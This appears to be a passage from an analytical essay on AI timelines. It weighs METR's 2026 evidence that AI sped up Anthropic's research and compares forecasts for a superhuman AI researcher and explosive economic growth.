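The best recent evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

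METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues use this to calculate an AI-driven pace of about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The figure is sensitive to both the total speed-up and AI's share of it. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR got a total speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. With the same 80% share, the AI-driven pace would be between 1.08 and 2.5 times the old one.

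Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the gain, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Much of the acceleration also depends on unreleased models. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone who looked only at public models could instead see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos.

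Other explanations are possible. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. OpenAI's models show no comparable change. On its internal version of Epoch's index, they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch measured from late 2024. Anthropic may have got more out of AI than OpenAI has, but one company's index is weak evidence that the whole industry is moving twice as fast.

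People already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Naam writes that the company expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, but Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, after reading METR's report, that Anthropic had apparently already passed the threshold.

Even if AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, this does not establish that r is above 1, because better tools could raise the pace once without making it keep rising. Strong evidence would be each efficiency gain arriving sooner than the last while the number of people and chips stayed the same. Nobody has observed this, because AI companies are still adding both. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion.

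### An economy-wide change in growth

The last of the four thresholds has the best-established measure, because national statisticians estimate output every quarter, but it has no agreed critical level. Writers on explosive growth often use 30% a year, which would stand out in a single year's figures. But the industrial revolution changed the world without anything like 30% growth, so a comparable effect could come with much slower growth and take decades to detect.

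Extrapolating past economic growth also can't produce a forecast of explosive growth, because US growth has stayed near 2% a year for a long time and would never reach 30% on that trend. Such a forecast has to come from a model of how AI would affect the economy.

In a simple model, every product needs many kinds of work in fixed proportions. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work at no cost, and the people it replaces move to the remaining work, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *a*) times its old level. Automating half of all work would double output. Spread over ten years, that would add about 7% a year to growth, enough to change society but far below 30%.

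Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by almost 14. If other sources contributed 2% a year, AI would have to take over about 91% of all work within the decade. Automating offices would not be enough, so the date would also depend on robots, factories and electricity. The 91% figure assumes that the economy needs different kinds of work in fixed proportions. That may be too strict, because people can buy more of whatever becomes cheap and AI could invent products that need little human work. But the figure could also be too low, because AI costs money and displaced programmers would need time to retrain as nurses.

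The delay between automated research and transformed economic growth is unknown. American factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric power. AI might help companies reorganise faster, but even a forecaster who knew the exact date of the first superhuman AI researcher would have to guess how much faster.

### The open forecasts

The forecasts now open range from 2027 to about 2050, but they do not all concern the same event.

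| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
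| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and the company could build a useful AI researcher by then without meeting Lifland's stricter definition. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi also complains that people discuss "timelines" without saying which milestone they mean. thezvi is a little more cautious than Lifland and colleagues about the superhuman AI researcher, and puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

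The two questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, suggest how much a definition can matter. The easier one asks for a system that can pass a conversation test, interpret ambiguous pronouns, do well in school mathematics and play an old video game. The harder one's requirements include passing a stricter conversation test and assembling a model car. By July, each question had drawn between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, and the forecast dates were more than four years apart. Since both groups came from the same site at the same time, most of that difference probably comes from the definitions.

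The much larger gap between Lifland's group and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel must come mainly from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares AI with professionals at the 90th percentile in mainly non-physical work. Lifland and colleagues set a harder test, requiring AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, yet they see a substantial chance that AI will meet it before 2028. The median forecast of the superforecasters on the institute's panel is 2047, close to that of its experts.

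The wording of the institute's question makes its date somewhat later, because the experts were estimating when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which includes any delay in recognizing it. The dates also assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by then is about 40%. Neither detail could explain a difference of more than twenty years. The survey came before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic, and some of the experts may have changed their minds since.

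Lifland and colleagues get similar dates from several methods. They get July or September 2027 by extending recent gains in research taste (the ability to choose promising experiments) and mid-2028 by extending self-reported coding uplift. When they keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, the median date is February 2027. The median moves later if they also require a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because the pace would then have been rising more slowly than in most of the other runs.

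The methods are not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Most rely on METR's estimate for Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would move several dates together. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one the group now infers. The model may have been badly wrong about the speed of automation, or METR's estimate may be too high. The group leans towards the first explanation, but Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google give some reason to suspect the second.

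*AI 2027* can look too cautious or far too bold, depending on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI already speeds up research as much as it does five months from now in the scenario. Naam finds that the tasks AI can do in real research are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario claims. Both findings could be right if AI can greatly speed up research while reliably completing only short tasks.

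The group's dates have also moved a lot within months. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues thought one would probably arrive in 2027. A date that can move by about a year in three months needs a margin of at least a year, even though forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes.
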